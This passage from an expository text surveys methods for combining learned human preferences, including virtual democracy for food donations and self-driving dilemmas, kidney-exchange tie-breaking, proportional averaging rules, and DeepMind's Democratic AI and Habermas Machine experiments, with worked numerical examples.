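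These bounds offer little reassurance for a language model. OpenAI's 40 or so contractors supplied about 5,000 comparisons each (n) for InstructGPT. With the 4,096 features (d) of a 7-billion-parameter model, √(d/n) is 0.9, and multiplying it by 40 judges gives 36, when the largest possible loss might be 1 or 2. The method suits problems with a few agreed features and judges who answer many questions. The proofs also treat the features as fixed, whereas ordinary reward models learn them during training. In a real policy, the features also conflict, since an answer can rarely become both more thorough and shorter.

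Even when everyone is honest, the median has the drawback of ignoring how strongly people feel. If nine judges in ten give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the tenth gives it 5, the average is 0.41 and the median is −0.1. More of the feature would raise total welfare, but the method provides less. The promised convergence to the best policy depends on the median and the average converging as the number of judges grows, which doesn't happen when preferences are this lopsided.

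## Allocating food donations and kidneys with learned preferences

Since 2017, researchers have used pairwise comparisons to design systems that decide which charity should get a food donation or which patients should get a kidney. As in the first two stages of RLHF, people compare options and a model learns scores that predict their choices. Most of these systems don't use reinforcement learning. A food charity chooses from a list of organisations, so a program can score them all and pick the top one. A chatbot can write too many different answers to score them all, so developers train a policy to find good ones.

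The judges are often different too. Some are donors, volunteers or charities with a stake in the result, and a few dozen of them may each answer enough questions for designers to fit a separate model to each judge. Designers then have to choose when to combine the judgments.

### Pooling, voting and averaging

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to combine people's judgments. *Pooling* fits one scoring rule to everyone's comparisons, as RLHF does. *Voting* fits a separate model to each person, uses the models to rank the options in every new case, and combines the rankings with a voting rule. *Averaging* also fits a model to each person, but averages the models' parameters into a single scoring rule, which it applies to every case.

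The three designs can give different results for the same people. Suppose one person's fitted scores put option a ahead of option b by 4, while two other people's scores put b ahead by 1.2 each. Voting picks b by two to one. Averaging picks a, because its mean lead is 0.53. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first person chooses a 98% of the time and the others choose it 23% of the time, so a wins 48% of the pooled comparisons and pooling narrowly picks b. Voting ignores the size of each person's gap, while averaging counts it in full. Pooling counts it only in part, because the probability of choosing an option cannot exceed 100%, however large the gap.

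A model fitted to one person's choices produces large gaps if that person answers consistently, whether or not they care much about the result. Averaging the raw parameters therefore gives consistent people extra influence.

### Models as voters

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *virtual democracy* for learning a model of each voter and letting the models vote on new cases. Ideally the voters would decide every case themselves, but they don't have time, so the models vote in their place.

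Kahng and colleagues built on *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which applied the idea to self-driving cars. Its data came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. About 1.3 million people had made 18.3 million comparisons, or roughly 14 each. The researchers described each outcome by 23 features: whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were in total, and how many belonged to each of 20 types, such as female doctors, elderly men and dogs. They used Thurstone's model of comparisons to fit a weight on each feature for every voter.

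A car in an emergency has a fraction of a second to choose, which is too little time to run 1.3 million voters' models. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore averaged the models' weights in advance, and their system picks the outcome with the highest average score. They intended the system only for cases where every technical way of avoiding harm has failed and the law does not determine what to do.

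After this averaging, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The averaged model represents society as one set of scores plus random errors that follow the same bell curve for every option. Any ranking that puts a higher-scoring option above a lower-scoring one is then at least as likely as the same ranking with those two swapped. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring option wins, or ties for first place, under every rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in a ranking. The Borda and Copeland rules both qualify. Under these two rules, removing a losing option also never changes the winner, though it can with ordinary voters.

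The theorem does not show which voting rule is best for a divided population. Voting rules give different results when groups of voters hold different rankings, but the averaging step has already combined the groups' preferences into a single scale.

On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model chose the same outcome as a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. Averaging therefore lost little of what the individual models contained, but this comparison does not measure how well those models represented the voters. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the test cases.

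The individual models may be inaccurate. Simulations with ten features found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. The real voters had answered only about 14 questions each, with more than twice as many features. Wojtowicz and colleagues later fitted similar models to Moral Machine users who had answered many more questions. Those models correctly predicted only 60.1% of the choices held back for testing, compared with 50% for guessing.

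Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this error to cancel out across voters. They also cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution. Each voter's model then depends partly on other people's answers, which makes it more accurate but less specific to that voter.

The choice of features limits what people can express. The Moral Machine data include gender and profession, which many people think should not decide who lives, and leave out the probability and degree of harm. A voter who objects to counting gender can ignore it in their own choices, but cannot keep other voters' gender preferences out of the average.

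### Why Borda tolerates bad predictions

With fewer voters and more time, a system can predict a ranking from each voter's model and combine the rankings with a voting rule. Kahng and colleagues ask which rule is most likely to give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the voters' true rankings.

They assume that each voter has a true ranking and that the learned model produces a noisy copy of it. The probability of a particular copy is proportional to

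φ^(number of pairs in the wrong order)

where φ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller φ means a more accurate model. Statisticians call this the Mallows model. They usually apply it to people who make mistakes about a shared truth, whereas here each voter has a separate truth and the machine makes the mistakes.

By the main theorem, if two options' average Borda points on the true rankings differ by a large enough margin, the chance that the predicted rankings reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The required margin depends on how well the models distinguish options ranked close together. If they correctly order two options κ places apart 90% of the time, the required margin grows only slightly faster than κ.

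Borda has this property because it adds up positions over all voters, so independent errors largely cancel. Rules that follow pairwise majorities, such as Copeland and Kemeny, lack this protection. Suppose 19 voters split 10 to 9 on a pair of options, and each voter's model has an independent 90% chance of predicting that voter's preference correctly. The predicted majority is then wrong 37% of the time. Under Copeland, this reversal moves a whole win from one option to the other, while each wrong prediction under Borda shifts only one voter's points. Kahng and colleagues prove that in some cases with clear margins, every rule that follows majorities is still likely to put two options in the wrong order.

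The usual loss function in RLHF produces a Borda ranking as a by-product, but designers of virtual democracy systems have a statistical reason to choose Borda. That reason depends on the models' errors being independent. If all the models lack a feature that matters to voters, such as whether a food pantry has a refrigerator, they will tend to err in the same direction, and adding voters won't help. Borda can also favour a compromise over the majority's choice even when every prediction is right, an objection the theorem doesn't address.

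### Food donations in Pittsburgh

Virtual democracy's most developed application is a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations such as food pantries and housing authorities. For each donation, a dispatcher chooses among hundreds of possible recipients. Choosing a nearby one saves the volunteer a long drive, but a more distant one may serve poorer people or have waited longer for a donation.

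*WeBuildAI*, by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, describes how donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff spent a year designing an algorithm to match food donations with recipients. The researchers wanted the people affected to settle the trade-off between equity and efficiency. They cite Boston, which never adopted a supposedly fair algorithm for school start times because its designers had overlooked values and constraints that mattered to residents.

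The group of voters was small. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, use models of 18 of these stakeholders, while Baharav and Wojtowicz and their colleagues each use data on 19. In each comparison, a participant saw two possible recipients described by seven features:

- the travel time from the donor
- the size of the organisation
- access to food in its neighbourhood
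- the neighbourhood's median household income
- its poverty rate
- the number of weeks since the organisation last received a donation
- the number of donations it had received in the past three months

Participants also saw whether the donation was a common or uncommon type. This was the same for both recipients, so it could affect a choice only by changing how much the other features mattered.

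Kahng and colleagues report that each voter made roughly 100 comparisons and that the resulting models predicted about 90% of choices correctly. Wojtowicz and colleagues had 45 comparisons from each participant, fitted a weighted sum of the seven features, and predicted 79.5% of held-out choices correctly. The 90% accuracy therefore does not carry over to every model of the same people, but because the models and the data both differ, these figures do not isolate the benefit of asking more questions.

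When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. The system then presents its recommendations, with an explanation, to the charity's staff, who make the final decision.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on historical data, where it distributed donations more equitably than the human dispatchers without reducing efficiency. This test could not show how volunteers and recipients would have responded to the different matches. Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the combined algorithm and considered it fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. However, Lee and colleagues warn that the way people build their models may influence the beliefs they express, so a different procedure might have produced different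 models.

It is unclear whether the algorithm ever went into routine use. In 2019 Kahng and colleagues described deployment as a goal of the collaboration. The researchers are still exploring and evaluating ways to scale up the framework, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* page, which describes work with an international food rescue organisation.

The stakeholders' models can also be combined without a voting rule. Pardeshi and colleagues study how to use a decision maker's past choices to infer how that person weighs different people's interests. A manager who prefers an action worth 3 to one person and 0 to another over an action worth 1 to each probably cares about total welfare. The opposite choice suggests more concern for whoever is worst off. The researchers simulated such choices using the Pittsburgh models, and their algorithm recovered the simulated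 weights more accurately with more data and less noise. This approach would reproduce an existing manager's priorities, whereas Lee and colleagues wanted the stakeholders to set new ones.

*Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a platform for a similar problem in Indiana that learns no preferences. When a buyer rejects a truck's load, the platform finds the food bank nearest to the driver's starting point and the one nearest to the destination, and offers the load to whichever has so far received less food per person it serves. The platform went into use in April 2024. Drivers never travel more than three times as far as on the best route that passes a food bank, and in simulations for Indiana they travelled 12% further on average. The researchers prove that no method can guarantee both a limit below three and meaningful fairness.

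The Indiana rule is easy to explain and comes with guarantees, but its designers decided that fairness means equal amounts of food per food-insecure person. In Pittsburgh, participants could decide for themselves how to weigh poverty, distance and past donations, so nobody can predict from the design alone how evenly the food will be spread.

### Kidney exchange

Many patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie for the maximum.

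Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2018) used human comparisons to break these ties. Noothigattu and colleagues summarise the method. The researchers asked 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare eight simplified types of patient, and pooled the answers into one weight w for each type. The weights follow the Bradley–Terry model in its multiplicative form, where w is e raised to the power of the score:

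P(type 1 preferred to type 2) = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

Among the sets of swaps with the most transplants, the algorithm picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight. The weights therefore affect who receives a kidney but never reduce the number of transplants.

Noothigattu and colleagues object to treating these weights as the social benefit of helping a patient. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's weight is nine times as large, but treating that patient is not necessarily nine times as valuable. This can matter when the algorithm adds up weights. Suppose people prefer young patients to middle-aged ones 75% of the time, and middle-aged ones to old ones 75% of the time. The three weights are then 9, 3 and 1. A set of swaps that helps one young and two old patients has a total weight of 11, and one that helps three middle-aged patients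 has a total of 9, so the algorithm picks the first. If it instead added up the Bradley–Terry scores, which are the logarithms of the weights, the totals would be 2.2 and 3.3, and it would pick the second. The comparisons do not show which total is right.

In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the exact weights made little difference as long as they ranked the patient types in the same order. But with weights, some types of patient received noticeably more kidneys, and others fewer, than without any priorities.

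All such methods assume that people have stable preferences to learn. Research teams led by Kyle Boerstler and Vijay Keswani tested this assumption for kidney allocation by asking the same person some questions more than once. Each question described two patients by their elderly dependants, years of life gained, obesity, weekly working hours and years on the waiting list. Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed 77 respondents, who had each made about 480 comparisons on average. About 23% of the comparisons repeated an earlier question, and respondents changed their answers to 6.9% of these repeats.

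This rate is low enough to suggest that carelessness explains few of the choices, but its consequences depend on why people changed their answers. Random slips tend to cancel out when many models vote. But if people change their minds as they think more about the problem, their early answers reflect a view they no longer hold, and a virtual voter trained on those answers will keep voting for that view until somebody retrains it.

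In the same data, weighted sums appear to miss part of how people reason. A weighted sum gives the tenth extra year of life the same value as the first. Wojtowicz and colleagues added a squared term for each feature, so its importance could grow or shrink as the feature increased. Accuracy on the repeated questions rose from 89.9% to 92.5%, close to the 93.1% they consider the limit for any model of an individual, given how inconsistently people answered. The richer model fitted 56 of the 77 people better.

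On the Pittsburgh food data, where each person had made only 45 comparisons, adding squared terms reduced accuracy from 79.5% to 77.6%. Designers can therefore use a more realistic model of each voter only if each voter answers many questions. The simpler model may reduce the group's total welfare only slightly. If the richer model of the kidney data is right, a system that maximised total welfare using plain weighted sums would lose only 1.1% of it.

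### When averaging silences a minority

An allocation system applies the same scoring rule repeatedly, so a group that loses one decision may lose nearly all of them. Baharav and colleagues study this problem for averaged models. They call a rule *individually proportional* if, in the long run, every group of voters with the same weights agrees with the rule's ordering of pairs at least in proportion to the group's size. A group that makes up 40% of the voters, for example, should agree with the ordering of at least 40% of pairs.

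The ordinary average can violate this standard badly. Suppose 60% of voters want donations to go to large organisations and 40% want them to go to small ones, with equal strength. The average weight on size is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Because this weight is positive, the rule always ranks large organisations first when the options differ only in size, so the minority's preferences never change a decision in those cases.

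Baharav and colleagues propose the *angular mean*, which treats each voter's weights as a direction and ignores their overall size. It chooses the direction θ that minimises

Σ αᵢ × (angle between θ and θᵢ)²

where θᵢ is the direction of group i and αᵢ is its share of the voters. The angle matters because it determines how often two rules agree. A rule orders two options according to the side of a dividing plane on which the difference between their features falls. If such differences are equally likely to point in every direction, two rules at an angle of 0° always agree, two at 90° agree half the time, and two at 180° never agree. In general they agree on a share 1 − angle/180° of pairs.

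The main theorem shows that the angular mean is at most (1 − αᵢ) × 180° from group i's direction, so every group agrees with at least its proportional share of the decisions. The proof is by contradiction. If the angular mean were further than this from some group's direction, another direction would have a smaller sum of squared angles.

For example, suppose the two groups disagree about size but both care a little about poverty. The 60% group puts a weight of 0.98 on size and 0.17 on poverty, and the 40% group puts −0.98 on size and 0.17 on poverty. These directions are 160° apart. The ordinary average is 31° from the majority and 129° from the minority, so the majority agrees with 83% of its decisions and the minority with only 29%. The angular mean is 64° from the majority and 96° from the minority, so they agree with 64% and 47% of its decisions. It reaches this more even split mostly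 by giving more weight to poverty, on which the groups agree.

If the groups disagree about size and care about nothing else, their directions are opposite. The angular mean then lies 72° from the majority's direction and 108° from the minority's, which gives them exactly 60% and 40% of the decisions. To do this, it must put a weight of 0.31 on size and 0.95 on some other feature that neither group cares about. That feature then works much like a lottery, giving the minority its share of the decisions but often for a reason that neither group holds.

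The theorem assumes that differences between options point in every direction equally often. This assumption fails when features are correlated, as poverty and income usually are, but the angular mean stayed proportional when Baharav and colleagues tested other distributions. Angles also depend on the units of measurement, so designers have to put the features on comparable scales first.

Even with a long-run guarantee, a group can do badly on a particular day. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed weighted sum can guarantee every group its share within each batch of options, though the expected shortfall shrinks quickly as batches grow. A rule that adapts to each batch, such as *Proportional Sequential Borda*, can do better. It picks the Borda winner for first place, reduces the voting weight of those who helped it win, and repeats the process for each later place.

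The researchers compared these rules on three sets of real preferences. They report how many times its proportional share the worst-off voter received. Dividing these figures by the number of voters gives the share of pairs on which the collective ranking agreed with that voter:

| Features and rule | Food (19 voters) | Kidneys (404 voters) | Moral Machine (137 voters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, ordinary average | 58% | 33% | 81% |
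| All features, angular mean | 58% | 33% | 81% |
| Two most divisive features, ordinary average | 10% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Two most divisive features, angular mean | 15% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Two most divisive features, Borda | 9% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Two most divisive features, Proportional Sequential Borda | 30% | 19% | 22% |

In the original data, voters' preferences were so similar that the ordinary average and the angular mean nearly coincided. The choice between them mattered only after the researchers dropped all but the two features that divided voters most. The angular mean then gave the worst-off voter more than the ordinary average on all three datasets, but less than Borda on two of them. When the researchers also selected small samples of sharply divided voters, Borda often fell below the proportional standard, while the angular mean did not.

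This standard guarantees an individual very little. One voter in 404 is entitled to agree with 0.25% of the decisions, so the angular mean's 0.8% is more than three times that voter's share, even though the ranking contradicts the voter almost every time. Tossing a coin for each decision would give every voter 50%. The guarantee is more useful for large groups with nearly identical preferences because, unlike a coin toss, it protects a 40% minority and a 60% majority at once.

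### Judging a rule by its effects

The stakeholders in Pittsburgh included organisations that receive the food, and under Borda, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. To look for rules that remove this incentive, Wojtowicz and colleagues study a rule's effects on people instead of its parameters.

As in their analysis of RLHF, utilities are weighted sums of features and every choice is between two options. For one such choice, let d be the features of the first option minus those of the second, and let p be the probability that the system picks the first. The *impact* of the system is the list of numbers

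ψ = average of (p − 1/2) × d

over all the choices it will face. Multiplying each number by a person's weight on that feature and adding up the results gives that person's average gain compared with tossing a coin. Parameters affect welfare in a complicated way, but impact affects it in a simple one. The possible impacts form a solid with flat faces, called the *impact space*, and the highest total welfare is always at one of its corners. A promise that nobody will fall below a certain level of welfare just cuts off part of the solid.

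Suppose a charity faces two kinds of choice equally often. In one, the recipients differ only in size, and in the other, only in the poverty of their neighbourhood. Ana values a large recipient over a small one at 4, while Ben and Carl both value it at −1. All three value the poorer neighbourhood at 1. The impact space is a square, since the charity can lean either way on size and either way on poverty. Everyone agrees about poverty, so the rules differ only in how they settle size:

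| Rule | How often the large recipient wins | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare | Always | 0.42 |
| Follow a random person | One time in three | 0.19 |
| Follow the majority | Never | 0.08 |

Maximising total welfare rewards exaggeration. If Ben claims to value large recipients at −10, the total for size becomes negative and the charity switches to small ones. The other two rules are strategyproof. They depend only on which option each person prefers, so claiming a stronger preference has no effect, and claiming the opposite preference can only help the option that person likes less.

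Both are examples of *voting by issues*, in which the system settles each choice separately and an extra vote for an option never makes it less likely to win. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof in their setting. They also show that when everyone has the same preferences, these rules choose what is best for everyone.

As with pooled RLHF, a single model can match the effect of following a random person. Every impact inside the solid corresponds to exactly one set of model weights, apart from differences that never affect a choice. In the example, a weight of −0.69 on size makes the model choose the large recipient one time in three. The poverty choice must go the same way every time, which puts the target on the edge of the square. The model can approach that target by increasing the weight on poverty, but never reach it.

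These rules avoid exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, and in the worst case the resulting loss in total welfare has no upper limit. Even if Ana's preference for large recipients were a hundred times stronger, the random-person rule would still overrule it two times in three. To measure the loss in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences in four datasets and calculated how far the random-person rule fell short of the highest possible total welfare.

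| Dataset | Welfare lost |
|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% |

The losses were smaller where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether each feature should count for or against a recipient but differed on how much, so they disagreed mainly when features conflicted, for instance when the poorer recipient was further away. On all four datasets, welfare varied less from person to person under the random-person rule than under pooled RLHF or total-welfare maximisation, at least when people chose consistently.

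These percentages depend on estimates of how strongly each person feels, so people who answer consistently again count for more. The food figure also comes from only 19 people, with 45 comparisons each. As a rough estimate, the Pittsburgh charity might lose almost a third of the achievable benefit by ensuring honest answers, if participants would have told the truth anyway.

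## Training AI on group votes to share money and draft common statements

Most people who compared kidney patients or the victims of runaway cars would never be affected by the result. The AI company Google DeepMind has run two lines of experiments in which the judges are members of a group and the outcome applies to all of them. The outcome is a rule for dividing money in one line and a written statement of the group's position in the other.

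### A game about sharing

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a system to design a redistribution rule that people would vote for. They used an investment game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins, keeps some and puts the rest into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the redistribution rule divides it among the players. One player, the head player, receives 10 coins a round. The other three each receive the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the game.

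The researchers compared three standard rules, named after positions in political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the share of their own coins they contributed, so giving 2 coins out of 2 counts as much as giving 10 out of 10.

Suppose the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and the others each contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund is then 17 × 1.6 = 27.2 coins.

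| Rule | Paid to the head player | Paid to each other player | Contributions in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | Fell over time |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | Rose |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | Rose among poorer players, stayed flat for the head |

Under equal division, each coin returns only 0.4 coins to the player who contributed it, so every player does better by keeping their coins. The liberal egalitarian rule discourages the head player from contributing. In the example, that player ends the round with 8.9 coins but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. A good rule has to help the poorer players without giving the richest one a reason to stop contributing.

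### Votes as the training objective

The method repeats four steps:

1. People play the game under various rules.
2. Researchers train neural networks to imitate them. Each simulated player predicts how many coins a person would contribute next, and a formula predicts how that person would vote.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts a new rule to win as many simulated votes as possible against a rival rule.
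4. New people play under both rules and vote. Their choices test the learned rule and provide data for better simulated players.

In pilot studies, votes depended most on a player's relative payout, the coins paid to them divided by the coins they had received at the start of the round. The formula for a simulated vote is

P(vote for rule A) = σ(1.4 × (relative payout under A − relative payout under B))

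with relative payouts added up over the ten rounds. This has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, but with a separate score for each player. One extra coin over the whole game raises the chance of a vote from 50% to 67% for a player who receives 2 coins a round, and to only 53% for one who receives 10. The objective therefore favours paying poorer players, quite apart from their greater number.

The rule is a neural network that takes the four players' coins and contributions in the current round and outputs each player's share of the fund. It has no memory of earlier rounds, which makes it easier to describe and keeps it from tracking individuals. To find a strong rule to train against, the researchers ran a simulated tournament among blends of the three standard rules. The liberal egalitarian rule won, and the results contained no majority cycles.

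### What people voted for

In the main experiment, 2,508 people played under the learned rule and one of the three standard rules, then voted on which to play again for money. A rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's four votes. This is the same as following the vote of a randomly chosen member, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

Another 736 people compared the learned rule with a "rational" one, which the researchers had trained on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. The table shows the learned rule's share of the votes.

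| Rival | All games | Most unequal games (10, 2, 2, 2) | Equal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% | 57% | 71% |
| Libertarian | 61% | 62% | 60% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% | 44% | 65% |
| Rational | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it also penalized free riding by returning almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It had no advantage over its closest rival when inequality was greatest.

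The researchers also trained 61 former players as human referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In games where the head player received 10 coins and the others 4, 62.4% of 244 new players preferred the learned rule to the referees' decisions. The referees had rewarded the poorer players too little for large contributions. They had also practised on only a few games, whereas the network had trained on millions of simulated ones.

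The simulated voters predicted real votes only roughly. In the supplement to the preprint, Koster and colleagues report that simulated voters gave the learned rule 51% or 52% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality, while its real share ranged from 44% to 65%. A rule trained on simulated votes can suffer from over-optimisation, like any other policy trained on a learned score, so it was essential to test it on new people.

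Votes may also reflect self-interest more than a view about fairness. After voting, players answered seven questions about the two rules, and the best predictor of a vote was which rule the player thought would make them personally better off. Judgments of fairness also predicted votes, but less strongly.

### Maximising money instead of votes

The same group later studied a shared pool that can run out in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025). The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a rule hands out units to four players, who choose how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%, and the game ends early if the pool is empty. The researchers trained the rule, without using votes, to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game.

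Equal shares again encouraged free riding, and the pool usually collapsed. Shares proportional to each player's last return created a poverty trap, because a player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round and then had nothing to return. In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each of four rules for up to 40 rounds:

- With equal shares, 5% of games lasted to the end.
- With a half-and-half mixture of equal and proportional shares, 30% did.
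- With proportional shares, 60% did, but never with all four players still active.
- With the learned rule, 65% did, and in just over half of those all four players were still active.

Players kept about 150% more in total under the learned rule than under proportional shares. Inequality was also lower. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when incomes are equal and rises with inequality, was just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. The learned rule gave more equal shares when the pool was full. When a player returned nothing, the rule typically withheld units for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer.

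The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitates this behaviour. If R is the size of the pool and cᵢ is what player i returned last time, the player receives

R × [w/4 + (1 − w) × cᵢ/(total returned)], with w = (R/200)²²

When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone receives the same share. At 190 units w is 0.32, and at 150 it is almost zero, which makes the shares practically proportional. Players earned as much in total under this rule as under the first learned one, and the money was divided more equally. They later earned slightly more under a retrained network than under the simple rule, again with more inequality.

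Players nevertheless preferred the simple rule. They judged it fairer and easier to understand, and more of them wanted to play under it again. Maximising a group's income may therefore produce a different rule from maximising its approval. But the researchers explained how the simple rule worked and told players only the general aim of the learned one, which may account for some of the simple rule's popularity.

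*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of similar methods for auctions and taxes. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) applies them to networks in which each person has a local pool and shares it with neighbours.

### An election among drafts

The second line of experiments applies learned preferences to written opinions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system that drafts statements a group can endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

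Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion, and the system produced a group statement in three steps:

1. A language model read all the opinions and drafted many candidate statements.
2. A *personalised reward model* predicted how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's written opinion.
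3. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked the winner.

Members then ranked several of the system's statements themselves, and the same voting rule picked the one to discuss. They criticized it in writing, the system drafted revised statements, and the members voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

The system used a voting rule whose outcome does not depend on how many near-identical drafts there are. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as an example. This method picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. If three options form a cycle, it in effect ignores the narrowest majority. In the earlier cycle with majorities of 55%, 60% and 65%, it would ignore the 55% who prefer a to b, and choose b.

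An earlier version of the system instead added up predicted ratings or considered only the least satisfied member. Both approaches compare how strongly different people feel, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

The Habermas Machine follows the first two stages of RLHF but mostly replaces the third. The researchers trained the drafting model to imitate statements that participants had rated highly, without reinforcement learning. In use, the system selects among finished drafts, as best-of-N does, but it uses a simulated election instead of a single score. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

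### Agreement and division

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator and was offered a generous bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

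The human mediators in this comparison were ordinary participants with some training, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms professional mediators. The comparison also didn't include a round of criticism. In separate groups that had one, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. In a further experiment, revisions based on the criticisms did better than revisions made without them, so the improvement did not come only from seeing a second version.

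The researchers measured agreement within each group by subtracting the smaller share of opinion from the larger. A group in which four members agree with a proposal and one disagrees scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average after deliberation, and the share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In 75 other groups, members only read and rated one another's opinions, and agreement did not change.

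Reading other people's views was therefore not enough to bring groups together, but the AI may not have been essential either. Opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that working towards a shared statement brings groups together whoever writes it.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions in 2023. Agreement increased by a similar amount. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts. Unlike real citizens' assemblies, the sessions did not include evidence from experts.

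### Objections to machine-made consensus

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises three critiques from 2025 of the system's aim. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing the objective, training data and voting rule already means taking a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart argue that technical solutions of this kind take the politics out of political questions.

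Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, arguing that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that people may endorse it as a fair summary without sharing every view in it. This is a good defence of what the system can write, but its training rewards endorsement, and a vague statement may get more endorsement than an accurate account of a dispute.

Others object that participants never speak to one another. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure "a very controlled form of deliberation", and *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Private exchanges reduce social pressure, as Tessler and colleagues note, but they also give people less chance to build trust.

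It is also unclear whether the method works for large groups. The experiments had at most five participants per group, and the 2026 paper warns that larger groups might get short, bland statements. It suggests splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten, and finally combining the clusters. People could then inspect the statements at every level.

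However, combining groups in stages can distort the result. If every stage followed its majority, 216 people out of 1,000 could decide the final statement if they held six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating would make this very unlikely, but seating people by neighbourhood or political party could make it more likely.

Larger groups don't reduce the work for each participant. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. Using such representatives would bring the method closer to virtual democracy.

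### Where the votes are counted

Democratic AI combines people's interests during training. The training program adds up the four simulated players' chances of voting for the rule and adjusts the network to raise the total. Once training ends, the rule divides each fund without further votes. Anyone who wants to give a group more weight has to change the objective and retrain the rule.

The Habermas Machine keeps people's preferences separate until a voting rule combines them. Its reward model predicts each member's ranking from that member's opinion, so it makes different predictions for two people who disagree. An ordinary reward model would merge their judgments into one score. Designers can also replace the voting rule without retraining either model.

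A visible vote can still be unfair if the predictions that go into it are wrong. The 2026 paper warns that the reward model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. It suggests showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. The members' own vote provides a further check, but they can choose only among the statements that survived the simulated vote. Members may also misstate their opinions to influence the drafts, and nobody yet knows how well that would work.

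### Majorities and minorities

A rule can win a majority of votes while treating a minority badly. Suppose a redistribution rule raises the relative payout of each of the three poorer players by 1 over the game. According to the voting formula, each of them then votes for it 80% of the time. The rule's expected share of all votes is 60.5% if the head player's relative payout falls by 3, and 60.2% if it falls by 15. Once the head player is almost certain to vote against the rule, further losses to that player hardly affect the objective.

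Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, but argue that this is less serious in their game because, as in real economies, the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. Their argument is reasonable for the question they studied, but it depends on the minority being rich.
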